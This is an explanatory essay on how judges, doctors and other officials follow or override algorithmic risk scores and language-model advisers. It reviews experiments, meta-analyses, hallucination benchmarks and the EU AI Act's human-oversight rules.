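A points score on paper would provide most of these benefits, some in a better form. Any fixed rule makes decisions more consistent if people follow it. A defendant can check a sum of two numbers, whereas Eric Loomis could not check how his COMPAS scores were calculated. A court clerk can look up an age and count missed court dates faster than anyone can complete a 137-item questionnaire.

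Policymakers could also adjust a score calculated on paper as easily as a commercial one. For example, raising the cut-off in Jung and colleagues' 2020 bail rule from 3.5 to 4.5 would release everyone with a total of 4. Anyone could read the new policy and work out who it affected.

A home-made sheet might be harder to persuade colleagues with, but a score's authority can come from whoever endorses it. The National Early Warning Score is hardly more elaborate, but the Royal College of Physicians backs it. A supreme court or a sentencing commission could give a two-factor rule the same kind of authority.

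Scoring on paper has limits. People make arithmetic mistakes, and no nurse could recalculate a score for every patient every 15 minutes. A probation officer planning drug treatment needs the answers to the long questionnaire more than its total. Someone must also recheck the points when behaviour or policing changes, and paying a vendor to do this could be worthwhile if the contract requires it.

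A short score can also be a bad one. LASER's point system would have fitted on an index card, but it gave people points for contact with police, and those points led to more contact. Choosing the factors needs more care than setting their weights. A simple score makes a poor choice of factors easier to see but doesn't prevent it.

A long tool therefore has the strongest case where staff use its individual answers, or where a computer must monitor many people at once. Neither condition applies to a court that reads out a single number at a bail hearing. We still don't know whether judges would respond to a two-factor score as they do to the PSA, because the Dane County trial compared the PSA printout only with no printout.

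## How people and institutions follow AI advisers, 2022–2026

Large language models can diagnose a rash or work out which state's law applies to a car accident, sometimes better than the professionals they advise. A two-factor score can stand in for COMPAS, but it can't do either of these tasks. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a hypothetical accident case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had several versions, which differed in where the accident happened, whether the law set a firm rule or a looser standard, and which side seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, significantly more often than the judges did.

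In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 correctly answered 92.7% of 2,207 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. On a smaller sample from the same collection, 46 doctors working in dermatology scored 70.8%. The questions came from public tests, so the model may have seen some of them in training, but the gap is large.

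The old finding about risk tools may therefore not hold for these advisers. It may still hold for forecasts of a person's distant future, which depend on events that no model can have information about in advance. Llama 3 also did not outperform the judge in Dane County. For many other tasks, institutions now have to determine whether the advice is better than the decisions their staff already make.

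### Who is right when they disagree

Suppose an official and an adviser answer the same yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated. The adviser is right with probability a and the official with probability h. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so the adviser's share of correct answers among the disagreements is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The table shows what this means for 10,000 cases.

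| | Adviser 65% right, official 65% right | Adviser 95% right, official 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4,225 | 7,600 |
| Only the adviser right | 2,275 | 1,900 |
| Only the official right | 2,275 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 1,225 | 100 |

When an adviser and the person using it are each right 65% of the time, the adviser is right in half of their disagreements, and deferring to it gains nothing. COMPAS and the crowd of lay people were close to this case. When the adviser is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, the adviser is right in about 83% of disagreements, and overriding it usually does harm.

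An official facing the stronger adviser could still help by overriding it selectively, but doing so is hard. Suppose the official rejects 70% of the wrong advice in these disagreements and only 20% of the correct advice. That fixes 280 errors and adds 380, so the official is right in 94% of cases, which is far better than the official's own 80% but slightly worse than copying the adviser.

An adviser's mistakes and an official's are usually related, because some cases are hard for everyone. However much the mistakes overlap, the gain from always deferring to the adviser equals the difference between their overall accuracies. If the adviser is right 95% of the time and the official 80%, the adviser must be right in at least 80% of the cases where they disagree.

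An office that records no outcomes can't know which column of the table it is in. To find out, it could log 30 disagreements with the adviser and check who was right, which would take about 130 cases at the rate in the second column. If it judged the adviser better only when the adviser was right in at least 21 of the 30, it would be wrong less than 3% of the time in either situation. A radiology department could often do this, because later scans and biopsies show who was right. A bail court would struggle because of selective labels.

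### Doctors given good and bad advice

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three trials of doctors using AI. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), was a randomised trial comparing doctors who could use GPT-4 with doctors who had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the second, on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In the third, published in 2026, doctors improved whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. None of the three trials clearly showed that a doctor with the AI did better than the AI alone.

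*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested how bad advice affects doctors' diagnoses. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

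*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives good evidence that a short course in AI doesn't protect doctors from wrong advice. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, scores on them must have fallen by about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with such a faulty adviser would have done better alone. A hospital should also expect far fewer errors from a current model.

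Chanda and colleagues studied good and bad advice together, using mistakes the AI made on its own. They built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. Each of the 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could then change their own. The version tested used Llama 4 Scout, a much weaker model than the best of 2026.

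The counts in the study are enough to work out how CORA would have done without the doctors.

| | Correct answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |

In 171 cases, CORA was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, and in 48 cases the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The doctors switched to the correct answer in 110 of the 171 and kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48, so they followed good advice and resisted bad advice at almost the same rate, about 64%. Chanda and colleagues point out that this isn't the blind deference that the term "automation bias" suggests. The doctors were still less accurate than if they had always followed CORA, because CORA was right much more often than they were.

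Doctors adopted CORA's correct advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, doctors kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. These are small numbers, and the doctors themselves judged which sources were supportive. A doctor who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the study can't show that the citations caused all of the difference.

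### Wrong answers to short puzzles

Doctors can at least check a model's answer against their training. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested members of the public on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

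The first experiment had 359 participants, who each solved seven puzzles. Two-thirds of them could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o for help. The chatbot had hidden instructions to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way. These participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong answers 80%.

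| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot gave the correct answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot gave a wrong answer | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In later experiments with 935 more participants, neither a time limit nor payment for correct answers with immediate feedback removed the effect.

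The 80% figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were answers people often reach unaided. Participants without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. People did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, averaging about 51% correct (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%). The rise in confidence is more worrying, because an official who feels sure of an answer has less reason to check it.

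### Judges with a drafting assistant

The largest experiment with judges measured output because most of what judges write, unlike a reasoning puzzle, has no known answer. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on the country's statutes and court rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

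Training led judges to use the assistant more. Those trained on it sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 among judges who had the assistant but took only the general course. Districts with more judges trained on the assistant also resolved more cases. The estimated increase was 6.3% in a district where about 20% of judges had this training, which was the typical share. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise.

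The increase is surprisingly large given how little the trained judges used the assistant. By week 40, they had logged in fewer than 60 times on average, but if they alone produced the increase, each would have had to resolve around 30% more cases. The estimate compares whole districts and uses only one year of data from after the assistant was introduced, so it is less certain than the results on how often judges used the assistant.

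It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because higher courts may take years to reverse a bad ruling and Mehmood and colleagues could not yet observe reversals. They used a language model to compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the experiment began. The model rated the later ruling higher in 59% of pairs for judges with the assistant and training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers rated some of the pairs to check the model's ratings. These comparisons measure how well a ruling is written and argued, not whether the right party won.

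Some judges delegated more to an AI assistant than the researchers wanted. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that about a fifth of prompts asked the assistant for the best decision, or for legal reasoning or whole opinions with little input from the judge. Training reduced that share and moved judges towards tasks they could check themselves, such as improving a text.

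American judges use AI without any comparable experiment. In a survey of 112 federal judges described by Minnesota Lawyer (2026), more than 60% had used a popular AI tool in their judicial work at least once, and about 22% used one daily or weekly. Judge Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas, who co-wrote the study, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, but only after he has decided the case. According to PYMNTS, two other judges admitted in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors.

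### Teams that fall short of their best member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, mostly older kinds. It reports effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

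Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat the people by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. There was some reason to expect improvement, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss.

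Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same loss in experiments with generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results, which produced 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow bell curves, a random person with AI would outscore a random person without it about 65% of the time. But people with AI again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Only 171 of the effects allowed that comparison.

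Results varied widely between the experiments behind these averages, and the agents may have misread some papers. Comparing teams with the better performer is also slightly unfair to the teams, because picking the winner after seeing the scores favours whichever side was lucky. But the results fit well with the arithmetic of disagreements, which predicts that people who sometimes reject a stronger adviser will do better than they would alone but worse than the adviser.

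Vaccaro and colleagues also found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That pattern might come from other features of those experiments. If it holds up, a court could gain more by giving a model one job, such as checking citations, than by having a judge and a model answer the same question.

### Models that guess

Dividing work between people and a model is easier when the model declines questions it would get wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of this, which consists of factual questions from many fields that the model can decline to answer. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. It ranges from 0% for a model that declines every question it would get wrong to 100% for a model that never declines.

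The independent firm Artificial Analysis publishes the results as scores from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as correct ones. It compared 86 models when it introduced a harder version of the test in October 2026.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 60%, the first answers 18 of the remaining 30 wrongly and declines 12, so about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong. With a rate of 10%, the second answers three wrongly and declines 27. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives the first a score of 52 and the second 67. An official can rely on the second much more safely, because the questions it declines are identified as ones that someone else needs to work on.

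*Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, attributes much of language models' guessing to training and testing that reward it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing can only help. Artificial Analysis instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely than not to be right. In one example from the paper, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give a number if it knew. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1.

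### Too much deference, or too little?

People who worry about too much deference to AI can cite the planted errors, the puzzles and the judges' prompts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A model's mistakes may also be hard to notice because it states guesses as fluently as facts.

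Deferring to AI can also weaken the skill people need to notice its mistakes. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI get worse at working without it. This loss would not appear in an hour-long experiment. A hospital's doctors might do well with AI for years, and the hospital might discover how much skill they have lost only during an outage or after a faulty update.

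People who defer too little to an AI adviser reject good advice, and the resulting harm is easy to overlook because it rarely makes news. In the CORA study, the doctors would have got 36 more answers right by always accepting the system's answer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites other research in which people discounted an AI that was right. An institution that lets staff freely override a better adviser is accepting avoidable errors, which harm patients or defendants.

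Unaided judgement also has well-documented faults. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list studies finding that judges are influenced by irrelevant numbers, hindsight and whether a party belongs to their own group. Some asylum judges reach extremely different decisions, even though cases are assigned to them at random. Judges also occasionally fall for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely. Trusting judges over AI by default leaves these errors in place.

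The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the right amount of deference depends on how accurate the adviser is on the task. A hospital with good records showing that a model is right in 83% of disagreements should want fewer overrides, while a court should want more if its model often guesses on questions whose answers nobody checks. General advice to trust AI, or to be sceptical of it, will be wrong for one of them. The experiments also used models at least one generation old, so they may underestimate how much people lose by overriding the best current advisers.

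### A human who must decide

Most rules for AI advisers rely on one safeguard, a person who makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in courts, policing, schools and welfare. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

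These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which cover most public decisions about individuals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products, begin in August 2028.

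*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes Article 14 as apparently the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and finds several problems with it. The article requires the company that provides an AI system to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the court or hospital using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and time pressure. A provider might also think printing a warning is enough to meet this duty.

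Enforcement would be difficult too. One bad decision can't prove automation bias, since the official may have agreed with the AI for good reasons. Proving the bias normally requires many decisions, and it helps to know the correct answers. A company worried about fines could design its system so that people override it too often, because the Act doesn't name a bias towards rejecting AI advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that lawmakers may have accepted this, preferring some human error to a shift of power towards AI. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no clear standard for when oversight counts as effective.

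In an article published in 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan criticised the whole approach of relying on people to oversee government algorithms. In the earliest version, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require this oversight and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the job the policies give them, because they rely on bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. The policies also legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a human decides. This lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

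Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. The criticism applies well to *Loomis*, where the justices relied on judges' freedom to disagree with COMPAS without asking for evidence about how often judges disagreed or whether it helped.

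Some researchers reply that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) addresses the complaint that oversight merely legitimises imperfect systems, and sets four conditions for it to be effective. The overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. A bail judge who has four minutes to decide and is given the result of a secret formula has the power but lacks the knowledge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight more as the work of an organisation than of one person, and says it should also reduce the risks that people introduce by intervening.

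Field evidence supports part of this reply, because people do catch some errors. Allegheny County's call workers were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones, and the doctors in the CORA study resisted most of the wrong advice that contradicted their own correct answers. But the same doctors lost more by rejecting correct advice than they gained by resisting wrong advice. Green's demand for evidence about each arrangement therefore still seems right, since requiring a human signature doesn't show whether the oversight helps or harms.

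### What courts and lawyers advise

Norway's court administration has drafted guidance that would let judges use AI to draft summaries of the facts, improve language, check consistency and make templates from earlier cases. In October 2026 the Norwegian Bar Association objected that this went too far. It warned that a well-written and apparently balanced draft can frame a judge's analysis even if the judge meant to use it only as a tool (Gräsberg 2026, *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI*). The association opposes using AI to weigh evidence, apply the law or write reasons. It might accept AI help with language and structure once the judge has finished the text.

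The order of work matters in this proposal because a judge who decides before seeing a draft can't be swayed by it. Judge Rodriguez's practice reflects this. But the Colorado caseworkers who discussed a family before seeing its score mostly found reasons to dismiss the score. Deciding first protects judges from bad advice but also makes good advice less useful, so it suits work in which nobody can show that the model is better.

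In New York's legal system, the main problem is a lack of evidence about which AI tools to trust. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines all the state court system's AI rules, which were written after more than 1,500 cases in which AI had invented material such as citations. Lawyers must review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently, legal aid programmes must track their own error rates, and judges have to improvise their own tests. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that the legal system relies on procedures in place of evidence about the tools. He proposes shared measures of error, maintained benchmarks, and ways to test models on private court data.

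According to Lawfare, American judges can avoid the most advanced AI models, try them through personal accounts, or use whatever AI comes with their legal research software. They have no secure, court-run place to compare models and study their failures, so each judge learns from a few personal experiences, which is a poor way to estimate how often a model is wrong.

### Old tools and new advisers

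The table compares the court risk tools of the past century with language models that advise officials.

| | Court risk tools | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A score or category | An answer with reasons, often a full draft |
| Accuracy | Usually about equal to a short rule | Often high, on tasks no short rule can do |
| Evidence of accuracy | Later arrests and missed court dates | Good in parts of medicine, scarce for legal judgement |
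| Response of users | Selective use | Acceptance of some wrong answers, rejection of some right ones |
| Updates | The same formula for years | A new model every few months |

Institutions can still approve a tool before they have evidence that it works, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of legitimacy would predict. Mehmood and colleagues quote a 2024 judgment, issued two years before the experiment's results, in which Pakistan's Supreme Court called JudgeGPT "tailored to conform with Pakistan's legislative framework". But Pakistan's judiciary also sought evidence by letting researchers randomise who received the assistant, which few American courts have done with their risk tools.

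Fear of blame also carries over to AI advisers, where it can encourage people either to defer or to check. Mock jurors were harsher towards a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI, and overrides look wrong in hindsight more often when the adviser is more accurate, so people have reason to defer. But lawyers can be personally sanctioned for filing citations that AI invented, which encourages checking. Institutions can influence which fear dominates by deciding whether to discipline people for following bad advice, overriding good advice, or failing to record their reasons.

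Missing evaluation may be the explanation that applies most directly to AI advisers. Most of the tools Sargeant found in the British justice system had no public evaluation, and newer models make the problem harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it. If an agency spent two years testing a model, the supplier would have replaced it by the time the agency finished. The agency would do better to keep a set of past cases with known answers and test every new version on them before staff see it.

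Some advice can't be tested with such a set because it has no known right answer. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model followed precedent more closely than human judges did. Law students, whom few would consider qualified to be judges, were about as strict as the model. The model is better than the judges if precedent should be applied exactly, but it may be worse if judges should sometimes bend precedent to reach a fair result. No later event will show which view is right. A court can check whether the model cites real cases and describes them accurately, but it can't score a custody ruling the way Burgess scored paroles.

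Explanations also change how people respond to advice. The Colorado caseworkers had to guess the reasons for a score. A language model supplies an explanation, which can help people check the answer or persuade them to accept it. *AutoAnalysis* found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations. But *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. The most useful kind of explanation is probably a source that the reader can open, provided that someone checks it.

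Finally, one model can advise thousands of offices, so people who are supposed to check one another may all have the same adviser. If three appeal judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three start copying a model that is right 85% of the time, each judge becomes more accurate, but the panel's accuracy falls to 85%, because a vote can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Real judges already share some of their mistakes, as Dressel and Farid's participants did, so the actual loss would be smaller. Consulting different companies' models may not fully solve the problem, since Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families can make similar errors.

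A shared model also has advantages. Magistrates like those in Harris County would probably decide similar cases more consistently if they all consulted the same good model, so a defendant's outcome would depend less on which magistrate heard the case. A fault in one widely used model is also easier to find and fix than the separate habits of a thousand judges. Those benefits depend on someone comparing results across courts, because a court that looks only at its own cases would see its judges agreeing with one another and with the model even when all of them were wrong.
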